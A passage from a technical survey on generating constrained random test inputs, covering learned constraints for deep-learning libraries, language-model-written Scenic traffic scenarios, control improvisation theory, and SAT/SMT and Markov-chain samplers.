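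Palamedes matches each part of the function against a set of proof rules. An "or" in the function becomes a random choice in the generator, and a condition such as "x is between lo and hi" becomes a random draw from that interval. The resulting generator either stops, leaving this part of the tree empty, or draws a number x between lo and hi. If it draws a number, it builds the left branch in the same way from the numbers between lo and x − 1, and the right branch from those between x + 1 and hi. It never has to discard a tree. Lean checks a proof that the generator can produce every ordered tree and nothing else.

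Goldstein and colleagues evaluated Palamedes on 32 benchmarks from earlier work. Palamedes can also generate correctly typed programs in a small language, so no programs like "1 + true" need to be discarded. Its guarantee covers the set of outputs but not their probabilities. If the generator tosses a fair coin to decide whether to stop, half of the trees are empty and about an eighth contain a single number. Claessen and Hughes found the same imbalance in their random lists. Goldstein and colleagues leave the probabilities to a later tuning step.

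Often nobody has written the constraint down. The machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow have hundreds of functions that work on tensors (arrays of numbers), and many accept only certain combinations of shapes. A 3 × 4 tensor and a 2 × 4 tensor are each legal on their own, but PyTorch raises an error if a program multiplies them element by element.

Molina, Naziri and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning*, learned such rules by trial and error. For each of 183 functions, they generated 10,000 inputs, called the function on each, and labelled the input invalid if the call raised an error. They then trained a classifier to predict the label from the shapes of the tensors, without their values. They used the classifier to filter inputs from ACETest, an existing tool that extracts constraints from a library's source code and solves them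 to generate inputs. On the 41 functions they tested this way, the average share of valid inputs rose from 29.1 to 60.7 percent.

The filter also rejected many valid inputs. For one TensorFlow function, ACETest alone produced 235 valid inputs out of 5,000. The filter kept 332 inputs, of which 143 were valid, so it discarded about 90 valid ones. Over all 41 functions, the number of valid inputs per second fell from 58.3 to 42, although it rose from 13.4 to 17.9 for the functions on which ACETest had done badly. Molina and colleagues also tried the classifiers on 22 inputs known to trigger bugs. The classifiers accepted only 16, so a tester using the filter would have missed the other six.

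In the same experiment, ACETest's constraints for three PyTorch functions were so loose that all 5,000 inputs were invalid. The classifiers correctly rejected all of them, which saved time but left nothing to test. For PyTorch's batch matrix multiplication, random generation produced an average of four valid inputs in 10,000, so few that the classifier learned almost nothing from them.

Centaur, a tool by Naziri, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning*, produces explicit rules in place of a classifier. It works in three stages:

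1. A language model reads the function's documentation and proposes rules, written in a small formal grammar that covers shapes, data types and relations between arguments.
2. Centaur tests each rule on a set of inputs that are known to work. It keeps the rules that hold and removes redundant or suspicious ones.
3. An SMT solver finds shapes and other properties that satisfy the remaining rules, and a random sampler fills in the actual values.

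Using a language model helps because documentation is incomplete. For example, one PyTorch function has an undocumented requirement that its "output padding" be smaller than its "stride". The model's proposals can be wrong, so the second stage tests them against working examples, but this can accept rules that are too strict. If every working example happened to use two tensors of the same shape, "the shapes must be equal" would pass the test, and Centaur would never try the other combinations that PyTorch allows. The learned constraints averaged 94.0 percent precision, which falls when rules are too loose, and 94.0 percent recall, which falls when they are too tight. Of the inputs Centaur generated for PyTorch, 98.2 percent were valid. It found 26 new bugs in the two libraries, and developers had confirmed 18 of them by publication.

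Molina and colleagues' method and the second stage of Centaur both rely on the library to reject bad inputs. But a neural network that detects cars returns an answer for any image of the right size, including coloured static. Running the network on a road scene therefore doesn't show whether the scene is legal, so the engineer needs another source of constraints.

### Scenario programs written by language models

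One such source is a written description, which a language model can turn into a scenario program. Engineers already have many such descriptions in traffic regulations and accident reports.

Counting how many generated programs run can be misleading. Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *David vs. Goliath*, point out that a Scenic file containing only comments compiles without errors. They compared 13 models on 30 descriptions and asked 11 researchers to rate the simulations from five of them. The best of the five, GPT-4o, scored 52.8 out of 100, while the reference programs scored 93.8. Together, the five models earned 337 of 500 possible points on easy descriptions and 120 on hard ones. The smallest of the five, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced 21 working simulations to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 11, but its simulations often left out important parts of the description, while Gemini's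 were of high quality.

*Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, to write Scenic programs from 123 descriptions taken from regulations, crash data and a driving benchmark. The system first splits a description into parts, such as the road layout, the tested car, the other road users and the restrictions. It then writes the code for one part at a time, using similar pieces of existing Scenic code as examples. With this help, 76.4 percent of the programs ran, compared with none when the model had no instructions or examples. A person then compared each working simulation with its description, and the average match was 76.1 percent. Multiplying the two figures gives an overall accuracy of 58.2 percent. The road layout scored 90.7 percent, but the other road users and objects, which are usually what the test is about, scored only 58.2 percent. Newer models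 would probably do better, but these scores suggest looking for mistakes in the other road users and objects first.

Safa and colleagues limit the errors a model can make by having it fill in a form. They give GPT-4o mini a crash report with its sketch, and the model fills in fields for the weather, the road, the vehicles and the traffic rule that someone broke. Ordinary software then uses a template to convert the form into a Scenic program. Judged against forms that people had filled in, 97 to 100 percent of the model's entries were correct, depending on the category. If the report omits a detail, the converter inserts a default value from the template, and it sets every night-time crash at 22:00. Anyone who uses the 2,000 variations that Safa and colleagues generated for each scenario needs to know which details came from the crash and which from the template.

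In *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction*, Rong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use GPT-5 to turn a description of a traffic scenario into constraints, such as "the other car is 10 metres from the junction when the tested car is 30 metres from it". An SMT solver then finds a starting position, speeds and accelerations for the other car that satisfy the constraints. Because the tested car may not drive as predicted, the solver repeats the calculation during the simulation. On four scenarios, this made the success rate 23 percent higher than with a fixed plan.

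A solver finds a precisely timed encounter much faster than random sampling, but it returns one solution, with no stated probability. The system also assumes that vehicles never move sideways within their path, so it cannot express a swerve either. Rong and colleagues tested it on 80 descriptions and wrote the success criteria by hand. They warn that a mistake by the language model can carry through to the simulation, because the solver will satisfy the wrong constraint.

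### What a person still has to check

Software can check that a program compiles, that its requirements have a solution, and that every generated scene satisfies them, but not that the requirements match what the engineer meant. In Safa and colleagues' system, the language model compares its own form with the crash report and corrects it, which will catch slips but may miss anything the model misunderstood the first time. Safa and colleagues relied on people to measure the system's accuracy.

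The engineer can check more efficiently by looking separately for requirements that are too loose and requirements that are too tight. Viewing a few dozen generated scenes will reveal common errors of looseness, such as a car that starts astride two lanes, but it won't reveal missing scenes. To find those, she can describe recordings of real traffic in the program's parameters and test each one against the requirements. If a real scene breaks a requirement, that requirement is too tight. She should also look at some of the scenes and simulations that the sampler discarded, especially any in which the tested car behaved unusually.

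The engineer may be unable to describe a recording because the language has no term for something in it. Crash reports are particularly useful for finding these gaps because they are full of unusual events. Safa and colleagues' grammar lists only two types of vehicle, cars and trucks, but they prompt the model to invent a new term when none of the listed ones fits. A list of the invented terms would show the engineer which features the grammar still lacks.

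## Specifying realism and variety

A generator can satisfy every hard constraint and still produce useless data. It might return the same legal scene every time, or put an overturned lorry in half the scenes. The engineer must therefore also specify how often the inputs should look ordinary and how widely the generator must spread its choices. Control improvisation, which Seshia and colleagues suggested for this purpose, combines both requirements with the hard constraints.

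The theory began with programs that improvise jazz from a reference melody, which Fremont, Donzé and Seshia describe in *Control Improvisation* (2017). The results must follow the harmonic conventions of the style, resemble the reference without copying it, and differ between runs. They point out that fuzz testing, which feeds a program many random inputs to trigger bugs, has the same needs. Each test file must have the right format, or the program will reject it immediately. The files should also resemble real ones and differ from one another.

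### The three conditions

The theory treats each input as a word, meaning a finite string of symbols. An engineer can turn a scene into a word by rounding each parameter to a grid and listing the values in order. She then supplies a hard specification H, a soft specification S, limits on word length, and the numbers ε, λ and ρ.

The set I of "improvisations" contains every word of permitted length that satisfies H, so these are the legal inputs. The set A of "admissible" improvisations contains the members of I that also satisfy S. The generator draws a word w from a probability distribution D, which must meet three conditions:

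- **Hard constraint:** Pr[w ∈ I] = 1.
- **Soft constraint:** Pr[w ∈ A] ≥ 1 − ε.
- **Randomness requirement:** λ ≤ D(w) ≤ ρ for every w in I.

A positive lower bound λ gives every legal input some chance of appearing, which suits testing. An upper bound ρ stops any one input from appearing too often, which is enough for music. If the set I has N members, setting either bound to 1/N forces the uniform distribution, so the uniform sampling that hardware engineers use is a special case.

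For the braking system, H might require the lorry to touch the road, and S might require it to stand on its wheels. With ε = 0.02, at most 2 percent of the generated scenes may show an overturned lorry. This handles overturned lorries better than a hard constraint, which would either exclude them or allow any number of them.

S is true or false of each scene, but the soft constraint applies only to the distribution. Even ten overturned lorries in a row don't violate it, although they would be strong evidence that the generator is faulty. To check a generator from outside, the engineer needs a large sample. In 1,000 scenes she should expect at most 20 overturned lorries, give or take four or five, so 40 would indicate a mistake.

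Because of this difference, the generator may need to draw inputs from outside A as well as inside it, so an algorithm has to handle the complement of S too. Soft constraints also combine differently from hard ones. Two hard constraints are equivalent to a single one that demands both. But if at least half of the scenes must be wet and at least half must be dark, the generator could make every wet scene dark, or none of them.

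Hardware engineers use the term "soft constraint" differently. According to *Soft Constraints in SystemVerilog*, the solver disregards a soft constraint only if keeping it would leave no solution. A soft constraint for fog would therefore put fog in every scene where fog is possible. The IBM engineers' hint that 30 percent of additions should come to zero is closer to the meaning in control improvisation.

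### When a generator exists

The engineer's numbers may contradict each other. Fremont and colleagues prove that a suitable generator exists exactly when these inequalities hold, where |I| and |A| are the sizes of the two sets:

- **1/ρ ≤ |I| ≤ 1/λ.** If no input may have a probability above ρ, at least 1/ρ inputs are needed for the probabilities to add up to one. If each must have at least λ, there can be at most 1/λ of them.
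- **(1 − ε)/ρ ≤ |A|.** The admissible inputs must carry a total probability of at least 1 − ε, and each can carry at most ρ.
- **|I| − |A| ≤ ε/λ.** Each inadmissible input must have at least λ, and together they may have at most ε.

If λ is zero, the two inequalities that contain it disappear. Fremont, Donzé and colleagues (2015) included no lower bound in an earlier version of the theory because they thought requiring every improvisation to be possible was too restrictive.

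The proof also gives a recipe for the generator. It gives each inadmissible input the minimum probability λ and divides the rest equally among the admissible ones. If that would push the admissible inputs above ρ, it gives them exactly ρ and divides what remains among the others. The resulting probability of an inadmissible input is

ε_opt = max(1 − ρ|A|, λ(|I| − |A|)),

which is the smallest value that the hard constraint and the randomness requirement allow. The finished generator needs only a biased coin and two lists. It tosses the coin to choose between A and the rest of I, then picks uniformly from the chosen list.

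In the paper's example, the inputs are variations on the three-bit string 001, and H forbids two adjacent 1s. That leaves five strings: 000, 001, 010, 100 and 101. S allows a string to differ from 001 in at most one place, which makes 000, 001 and 101 admissible. So |I| = 5 and |A| = 3.

Suppose first that ε = 0, λ = 0 and ρ = 1/4. No generator can meet these requirements, because only the three admissible strings may appear and their probabilities, at most 1/4 each, can't add up to one. Raising ε to 1/4 makes a generator possible, since only (1 − 1/4)/(1/4) = 3 admissible strings are then needed. One valid generator picks uniformly from 000, 001, 101 and 100, but it never produces 010.

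Setting λ = 1/10 rules that generator out. The problem is still feasible, because |I| − |A| = 2 is less than ε/λ = 2.5. The recipe gives ε_opt = max(1/4, 1/5) = 1/4, so the new generator draws from A with probability 3/4 and from the other two strings with probability 1/4. Each admissible string then has probability 1/4 and each of the others 1/8, which is above the required 1/10. The table adds three more settings for the same five strings.

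| ε | λ | ρ | Does a generator exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | No: it would need four admissible strings |
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | Yes: uniform over the three admissible strings |
| 1/4 | 1/10 | 1/4 | Yes: 1/4 for each admissible string, 1/8 for the others |
| 1/4 | 1/7 | 1/4 | No: the two inadmissible strings would need 2/7 in total |
| 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | Yes: uniform over all five |

The lower bound guarantees that the generator can produce every legal scene, but not that the tests will cover them all. Suppose, realistically, that the braking system has 10^10 legal scenes, of which 10^8 are admissible. A uniform generator would produce inadmissible scenes 99 percent of the time. With ε = 0.1, λ can be at most about 10^-11 and ρ must be at least 9 × 10^-9. If both bounds are as tight as possible, an admissible scene is about 900 times as likely as an inadmissible one, and the chance that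 10,000 tests include a given inadmissible scene is about one in ten million.

The bounds also depend on the grid. With a continuous range such as Scenic's `Range(10, 80)`, each exact distance has probability zero, so no positive λ is possible and every ρ holds trivially. Halving the grid spacing of all ten parameters multiplies the number of scenes by about a thousand, so the same ρ requires far less variety.

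### How hard the problem is

Two lists are enough for five strings, but a description with 100 yes-or-no features allows more than 10^30 words, so the generator has to work from the specifications without listing their words. *Control Improvisation* reduces the task to five operations on specifications: intersecting two, subtracting one from another, restricting the length of the words, counting the words, and drawing a word uniformly at random. If all five take polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the problem), so do building and running the generator.

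Deterministic finite automata meet this condition. They have a fixed number of states and read a word one symbol at a time, with each symbol leading to exactly one next state. To forbid adjacent 1s, the state only has to record whether the last bit was a 1. An algorithm can count the words by working backwards from the end. Of the five three-bit strings without adjacent 1s, three start with 0 and two start with 1, so a uniform generator chooses 0 first with probability 3/5. Two of the three strings that start with 0 have 0 as their second bit, so it chooses 0 again with probability 2/3. The last bit is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the probability of generating 000 is 3/5 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/5.

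In a nondeterministic automaton, one symbol can lead to several next states, so a word may have many accepting paths and the number of paths may exceed the number of words. The problem becomes #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary Boolean formula. The proof sets ε and λ to zero, makes every word admissible, and sets ρ = 1/N. A generator then exists exactly when there are at least N words, so a fast test for whether one exists could be used to find the exact count quickly by binary search on N.

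An unambiguous grammar derives each of its words in only one way, and the grammars of programming languages are often unambiguous. The problem can still be solved in polynomial time for an unambiguous grammar combined with a deterministic automaton. With two unambiguous grammars, the algorithm must count the words they have in common, which is #P-hard.

| Hard and soft specifications | Difficulty |
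|---|---|
| Two deterministic automata | Polynomial time |
| One deterministic automaton and one unambiguous grammar | Polynomial time |
| Two unambiguous grammars | #P-hard |
| At least one nondeterministic automaton or ambiguous grammar | #P-hard |
| Boolean formulas | #P-hard to solve exactly; SAT solvers give approximate solutions |
| Deterministic automata with several soft constraints | #P-hard; the paper's algorithm takes exponential time |

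For Boolean formulas, the approximate method avoids counting. It draws from A with probability 1 − ε and from all of I with probability ε, using a SAT-based sampler that is uniform up to a factor of 1 + τ. This always meets the hard and soft constraints but weakens the randomness requirement. The lower bound falls from λ to ελ/(1 + τ), and the upper bound rises from ρ to ρ(1 + ε)(1 + τ).

On the five strings, with ε = 1/4 and a perfectly uniform sampler, the method gives each admissible string a probability of 0.30 and each of the others 0.05, compared with 0.25 and 0.125 from the exact generator. Both new values fall outside the range the engineer asked for (0.10 to 0.25), though they stay within the theorem's weaker bounds. A large τ loosens the guarantee further, and the scalable sampler that the paper cites needed τ above 6.84.

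The last row of the table matters for traffic data because an engineer will probably want several soft constraints, such as one each for the weather, the time of day and the state of the lorry. With k soft constraints, the legal inputs fall into up to 2^k groups, according to which constraints they satisfy. The paper's algorithm chooses a total probability for each group by solving a set of linear inequalities. The number of groups can reach eight with three constraints and more than a million with 20.

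### Variety of the right kind

Thousands of scenes can differ only by a few centimetres in the lorry's position. Each might have a tiny probability, as ρ requires, while the test set has little variety. Fremont and colleagues considered requiring a minimum distance between outputs, but decided not to assume that a measure of distance exists.

Gittis, Vin and Fremont (2022), in *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation*, attach a label to each output and bound the probability of each label. In their example, a patrolling robot can pass through either of two rooms, with a million paths through the larger room and a thousand through the smaller one. If the robot picks uniformly among all paths, nobody can predict its exact path, but it enters the larger room 99.9 percent of the time. Labelling each path with its room lets them bound the probability that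 the robot enters each room. Further bounds limit the probability of each path among those with the same label.

For the braking system, the label could be day or night. Bounds of 0.3 and 0.7 would keep night scenes between 30 and 70 percent of the data, even if the description allows many more daytime scenes. The same two bounds apply to every label, so they can't require 90 percent dry roads and 10 percent wet. Bounds of 0.1 and 0.9 permit that mixture, but they also permit 90 percent wet roads and 10 percent dry. Separate soft constraints could set the proportions.

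Gittis and colleagues also replace the yes-or-no soft condition with a limit on the average cost of an output. A condition such as "cost at most 5" does not distinguish a cost of 6 from one of 100,000, but an average does. Their greedy construction gives the lowest-cost outputs within each label as much probability as the bounds allow, then favours the label with the lowest average cost.

In one small example, the outputs are three-bit strings with at least one 1. A string's cost is its value as a binary number, and its label is odd or even, depending on the number of 1s. Within a label, each string's probability must lie between 0.1 and 0.5. The odd strings 001, 010, 100 and 111 get probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, for an average cost of 2.2. The even strings have an average cost of 4.1. If each label must have a probability of at least 0.2, the lowest average cost any generator can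 achieve within these bounds is 2.58, by producing odd strings 80 percent of the time.

Choosing bounds for every label is laborious, but leaving them out can produce a generator with almost no variety. Gittis and colleagues give an example with two labels, each with one output of cost 1 and a thousand of cost 2, and a limit of 1.5 on the average cost. A generator that picks only the two cost-1 outputs, with equal probability, is valid. Another valid generator gives a quarter of the probability to each label's cost-1 output and a quarter to each label's cost-2 outputs, divided evenly among them. To select the second generator, they maximise entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over all outputs, where p is an output's probability. The first generator has an entropy of 1 bit and the second has almost 7.

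Other extensions handle environments that react, such as a test in which another car responds to the car under test. In *Reactive Control Improvisation* (2018), Fremont and Seshia let the generator and an adversary take turns choosing symbols. The generator must meet its constraints whatever the adversary does. How random it can be therefore depends on the "width", the number of different legal words it can still produce against the worst adversary, rather than on the total number of legal words.

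Their example is a counter that starts at zero and must stay between −2 and 2. The two players take four turns in total, and each turn adds one, subtracts one or changes nothing. There are 69 legal sequences, but the width is four because the adversary can push the counter towards the edge and force the generator to bring it back. No generator can therefore guarantee a ρ below 1/4. If the counter must also end at zero or above, the width is one. Finding a generator takes polynomial time for deterministic automata, but for temporal logic it is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

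Assuming an all-powerful adversary is often too pessimistic for testing. *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a regulator that tests a new delivery drone by flying a second drone near it. The two must never collide, and the second drone should visit four houses within ten minutes with a probability of at least 0.8, as unpredictably as possible. If the model allows the new drone to do anything at any moment, the second drone has to keep well away from it, and the regulator learns little from the test. A model with exact probabilities for the new drone's behaviour would allow closer encounters, but getting reliable probabilities takes many flights, which defeats the purpose of the test.

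Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues let the engineer combine three options: she can give a probability where she has good data, give a range where she has some, and leave the choice to an adversary where she has none. They measure randomness by causal entropy, the unpredictability of each action given only what has happened so far. A single lower bound on this entropy replaces λ and ρ.

### Soft requirements in Scenic

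Scenic has its own version of the soft constraint. In the line below, the number in brackets is the minimum probability with which the condition should hold:

```
require[0.5] carB can see ego
```

The paper that introduced Scenic suggests using such requirements to ensure that a training set has enough examples of a condition, such as at least 90 percent of images showing a car driving on the right side of the road. It also relates Scenic to control improvisation. The random choices in a Scenic program act as a more detailed randomness requirement, because they fix a whole distribution, whereas λ and ρ only set limits.

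The promised minimum depends on when the sampler decides whether to enforce the condition. Suppose that one car can see the other in 20 percent of scenes when nothing enforces it, and that p, the number in brackets, is 0.5. Scenic then enforces the condition with probability 0.5. If it decides once for each finished scene, and keeps to that decision however many attempts it rejects, then half of the scenes always satisfy the condition and the other half satisfy it 20 percent of the time, for a total of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60 percent.

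If Scenic chooses again after each rejection whether to enforce the requirement, too few of the accepted scenes satisfy the condition. Of 100 attempts, 20 satisfy it, and Scenic accepts them all. Scenic also accepts 40 of the other 80, where it doesn't enforce the requirement. Only 20 of the 60 accepted scenes, or 33 percent, satisfy the condition, well below the specified half.

In the 2020 paper, Fremont and colleagues define `require[p]` as a hard requirement that applies with probability p, and write that it ensures the condition holds with probability at least p. Taken literally, this definition is the second procedure, since a violation discards the whole run. If a share q of scenes satisfies the condition without enforcement, the share that satisfies it under this procedure is q/(1 − p + pq), which is less than p whenever q is below p/(1 + p). A 90 percent requirement therefore falls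 short if fewer than 47 percent of scenes satisfy the condition naturally, which is when an engineer is most likely to want such a requirement.

Scenic follows the first procedure, according to the documentation page *Scene Generation*. It selects which soft requirements to enforce, then samples the random values. After a rejection, it resamples the values but keeps the same selection of requirements. The example therefore gives 60 percent, and the promise holds. An engineer who wants exactly half can write 0.375, since 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

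Rare conditions can still appear less often than specified, because Scenic now stops by default after 2,000 attempts at a scene. If the condition holds in one scene in 2,000, about 37 percent of the searches that enforce it will end without a result, while those that ignore it succeed at once. If the engineer's script then asks for another scene each time a search fails, Scenic decides again whether to enforce the condition, which ends up in about 39 percent of the data instead of 50 percent. Raising the limit on attempts avoids this.

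Scenic also has no counterpart to the feasibility theorem. A program could require sun with probability 0.6 and rain with probability 0.6. If the two can't occur together, no generator can meet both requirements, because the probabilities add up to more than one. In Scenic, the conflict would show up only as a failed search for a scene that is both sunny and rainy.

### Where the similarity condition comes from

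All these results assume that the engineer can write S. The feasibility theorem uses only the sizes of I and A, so it holds whether S describes realistic scenes or an arbitrary set of the same size.

*Control Improvisation* offers a reasonable candidate for music. It describes an automaton, built from the reference melody, in which some steps follow the melody note by note and others jump to another part of it. S can then require the number of jumps in the last few steps to stay between a minimum and a maximum, since too few would produce a copy and too many would make the melody unrecognisable. An automaton can check this condition as it reads the notes.

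The example with 001 counts the places in which two strings differ, but counting the pixels in which two images differ does not work as an equivalent. Shifting a photograph of a road one pixel to the left changes a large share of the pixel values, although the picture looks the same. Erasing a distant lorry may change only a few hundred of the photograph's 600,000 pixels, but the correct output is then different. A limit on the number of changed pixels would accept the image with the lorry erased and might well reject the shifted one.

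Traffic scenes have meaningful parameters, which give an engineer more ways to specify realism. She could require each parameter to stay within the range found in recordings of real traffic, but this would allow unrealistic combinations, such as a common speed with a common gap that is much too short for that speed. She could instead call a scene admissible if it lies close to some recorded scene. This rules out such combinations if she can choose a sensible distance, but the rare events she wants to test are mostly missing from the recordings and so lie outside A.

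The inadmissible share ε won't necessarily supply those events either. The standard generator draws that share uniformly from everything outside A that H allows. If H allows lorries that hover or stand on their noses, they will appear alongside the overturned ones, perhaps far more often. A soft constraint therefore doesn't make up for a hard constraint that is too loose.

A third option is to train a classifier to recognise realistic scenes and use its output as S. The theory permits this because S only has to be something a computer can check. The guarantee then covers only how often the classifier accepts the generated scenes, and many accepted scenes may be unrealistic. Suppose that 1 percent of legal scenes are realistic, and the classifier correctly classifies 95 percent of the realistic scenes and 95 percent of the unrealistic ones. Of every 10,000 legal scenes, it accepts 95 realistic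 ones and 495 unrealistic ones. A generator that draws 90 percent of its scenes uniformly from the accepted ones would exactly meet a soft constraint of 90 percent, but only about 15 percent of its output would be realistic.

The result is much better if H and the program's own distributions already make most scenes realistic. If 80 percent of scenes are realistic to begin with, the same classifier and generator would give an output that is about 91 percent realistic. Most of the realism then comes from the scenario program, and the soft constraint improves it modestly.

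Soft constraints are more dependable when they control a named feature. For example, the constraint "at least 98 percent of lorries stand on their wheels" refers to a quantity in the scene description, and a program can check it exactly. The engineer still has to choose the percentage. She could take it from accident statistics, or lower it to get more overturned lorries for testing.

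## Drawing samples that satisfy the constraints

Once an engineer has written her constraints, an algorithm has to find random inputs that satisfy them. It should be fast and keep the distribution she specified. Few algorithms do both, and the best choice depends on the kind of input and how rare valid inputs are.

### Rejection sampling and pruning

Scenic draws scenes until one meets the requirements. This method, called rejection sampling, works for any constraint that a program can check. It is also exact, because the accepted scenes keep their relative probabilities.

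The sampler needs 1/p draws on average, where p is the probability that a random scene is legal. If there are ten independent requirements and each holds half the time, p is 1/2^10 and a scene takes 1,024 draws on average. Ten more such requirements would raise the average to about a million. The number of draws also varies a lot from scene to scene. At p = 1/1,024, 14 percent of searches would reach Scenic's default limit of 2,000 attempts without finding a legal scene.

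If the ten requirements concern ten separate random values, the engineer can redraw each value until its requirement holds. This takes an average of two draws per value, or 20 in all, and gives the same distribution. But in traffic scenes, several requirements usually depend on the same values. For example, moving a car back into its lane may make it overlap another car.

Fremont and colleagues reduce the computation needed by pruning. Before drawing any samples, Scenic removes positions that cannot lead to a legal scene, based on containment, orientation, size and reachability. For containment, the centre of a lorry 2.5 metres wide must be at least 1.25 metres from each edge of its lane, so in a lane 3.5 metres wide, Scenic can discard all but a strip one metre wide. For orientation, if two cars must be within 30 metres of each other and face at right angles, Scenic can discard most of the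 map away from junctions and sharp bends. For size, three cars side by side don't fit on a narrow road, so Scenic keeps only the parts of narrow roads that have another road close by. For reachability, a car that must enter a junction within 10 seconds, at no more than 15 metres per second, has to start within 150 metres of it.

None of these steps removes a legal scene, so rejection sampling from the remaining positions still gives exactly the right distribution. Fremont and colleagues report that pruning could cut the number of draws by a factor of three or more. Even a scenario that needs several hundred attempts yields a scene within a few seconds. Checking reachability also avoids running some simulations that would break the temporal rules.

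### Why repeated solver calls cluster

A SAT or SMT solver can find a legal input even if only one in a billion is legal. But calling it repeatedly doesn't produce a random sample, because it often returns the same solution when given the same formula. The engineer can add constraints that forbid the solutions already found, but the solver then tends to return one very similar to them.

Lai, Li and Luo (2025), in *SMT(LIA) Sampling with High Diversity*, attribute much of the similarity between successive solutions to the solvers' arithmetic methods, which tend to return values at the boundary of what the constraints allow. If the constraints place a lorry between 10 and 80 metres away, in steps of a centimetre, a solver might return 10.00, then 10.01, then 10.02. After a hundred calls, the lorry would have moved about one metre. Giving the solver a different random seed each time is fast,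 but the resulting distribution can be highly skewed, according to *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator*.

### Splitting the solutions into random cells

Hashing-based samplers avoid the solver's bias toward certain solutions by using it to list every solution in a small, randomly chosen part of the solution set. They choose that part with XOR constraints. Each constraint covers a random subset of about half the formula's true-or-false variables and requires the number of true variables in that subset to be odd or even, with equal probability. Any given solution satisfies each constraint with probability 1/2.

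Suppose a formula has 1,000 solutions. Seven random XOR constraints divide them into 2^7 = 128 cells, with about eight solutions in each, and the seven coin tosses select one cell. The solver lists the solutions in that cell, and the sampler picks one at random. A given solution lands in the selected cell with probability 1/128. If the cell holds eight solutions, the sampler then picks that solution with probability 1/8, so the overall probability is 1/1,024, close to the ideal 1/1,000.

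The cells vary in size, with a standard deviation of nearly three in this example, and a solution in a crowded cell has a smaller chance. UniGen, the algorithm that *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* introduced, therefore uses larger cells and rejects any whose size is too far from the target. The engineer sets a tolerance ε, which must be above 1.71. For a formula with N solutions, UniGen guarantees that each has a probability between

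1/((1 + ε)(N − 1)) and (1 + ε)/(N − 1),

and that a call returns a solution at least 62 percent of the time. The experiments used ε = 6, for which the paper's formulas accept cells of 26 to 62 solutions. With 1,000 solutions, UniGen would thus usually stop at four or five XOR constraints.

At ε = 6, the guarantee allows one solution to be 49 times as likely as another. In experiments, though, four million samples from UniGen on a formula with 16,384 solutions were almost indistinguishable from four million uniform ones, and nearly every call succeeded.

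To choose the number of XOR constraints, UniGen first estimates how many solutions there are, using approximate model counting. The counter also adds XOR constraints until a cell is small enough to list, then multiplies the number of solutions in the cell by the number of cells. It repeats this several times and takes the median. The estimate must be within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with a probability of at least 80 percent. For 1,000 solutions, that means an estimate between 556 and 1,800. UniGen needs only one estimate per formula, however many samples the engineer draws.

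Long XOR constraints are hard for solvers, so earlier hashing methods could handle only a few thousand variables without giving up their guarantees. UniGen shortens the constraints by applying them only to an independent support, a set of variables whose values determine all the others. In a scene description, these could be the bits of the scene parameters, and the remaining variables would be those a tool added when it translated the constraints. The largest formula in the experiments had 486,193 variables but an independent support of only 31, and UniGen took about 13 minutes per sample. Several formulas with around a thousand variables took two seconds. A scene with thousands of independent bits would still need long XOR constraints.

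### Markov chains

Hashing requires the engineer to round continuous quantities to a grid. A Markov chain sampler can work with them directly. It starts from one legal input and repeatedly makes a random move to another. Basset, Dang and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling of Shape Expressions*, use a chain called hit-and-run to generate test signals for control systems:

1. Find one legal point, using a solver or an optimisation algorithm.
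2. Choose a random direction and draw a line through the point in that direction.
3. Pick a point on the line at random, and repeat until it is legal.
4. Move there and return to step 2.

The distribution of the current point approaches the uniform distribution as the number of moves grows. For convex regions, which contain the line segment between any two of their points, the number of moves needed to get close to uniform grows only polynomially with the number of parameters. For other regions, it can be enormous.

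Suppose a lorry may be either 10 to 20 metres away and up to a metre left of the lane's centre, or 60 to 80 metres away and up to a metre right of it. On a plot of distance against offset, the legal scenes form two small boxes. From the middle of the first box, only about one direction in 120 leads to the second, so the chain may make hundreds of moves before it crosses. Until then, every scene shows a nearby lorry on the left. Basset and colleagues also describe a faster variant that changes one parameter at a time. In this example, it would never leave the first box, because reaching the second requires changing the distance and the offset together.

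The engineer can't tell from the output that the chain has missed a region. She can start several chains from very different legal points and compare their results, but this helps only if one of the chains starts in the missed region. *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* adds that convergence is often impractically slow, and that most versions adapted for hardware testing lost the guarantee of uniformity in exchange for speed.

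### Integers and bit-vectors

Many constraints on programs and tables involve integers. If an integer has a fixed size, such as 16 bits, a tool can replace it with 16 true-or-false variables and use a SAT sampler. This doesn't work for unbounded integers. No uniform distribution exists over an infinite set of integers, so samplers for these constraints aim for variety rather than uniformity.

Lai and colleagues describe an earlier tool, MeGASampler, which uses a solver to find one solution, works out a simpler set of constraints around it, and samples from those. The results tend to resemble the first solution. Their own sampler, HighDiv, starts with a local search, which changes one variable at a time to repair a broken constraint. Suppose the constraints are 3x ≤ 15 and x ≥ 2y + 1, and the search starts from x = 0 and y = 0, which breaks the second. An ordinary local search would set x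 to 1, the smallest value that repairs it, whereas HighDiv can pick any value from 1 to 5. It then fixes some variables at the values it found and runs a solver that makes random choices, to look for solutions the local search would miss.

HighDiv produced more varied solutions than MeGASampler in the same time. But nobody knows how likely HighDiv is to return any particular solution, so its tests, like those from a directed search, don't give a meaningful failure rate.

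### Sequences of states

When the four-state circuit described earlier receives random inputs, its seven possible sequences of states have probabilities between 1/16 and 1/4. Chakraborty and colleagues built TraceSampler to make such sequences equally likely. It counts the paths between states and chooses the middle and final states together, with probability proportional to the number of paths that pass through both.

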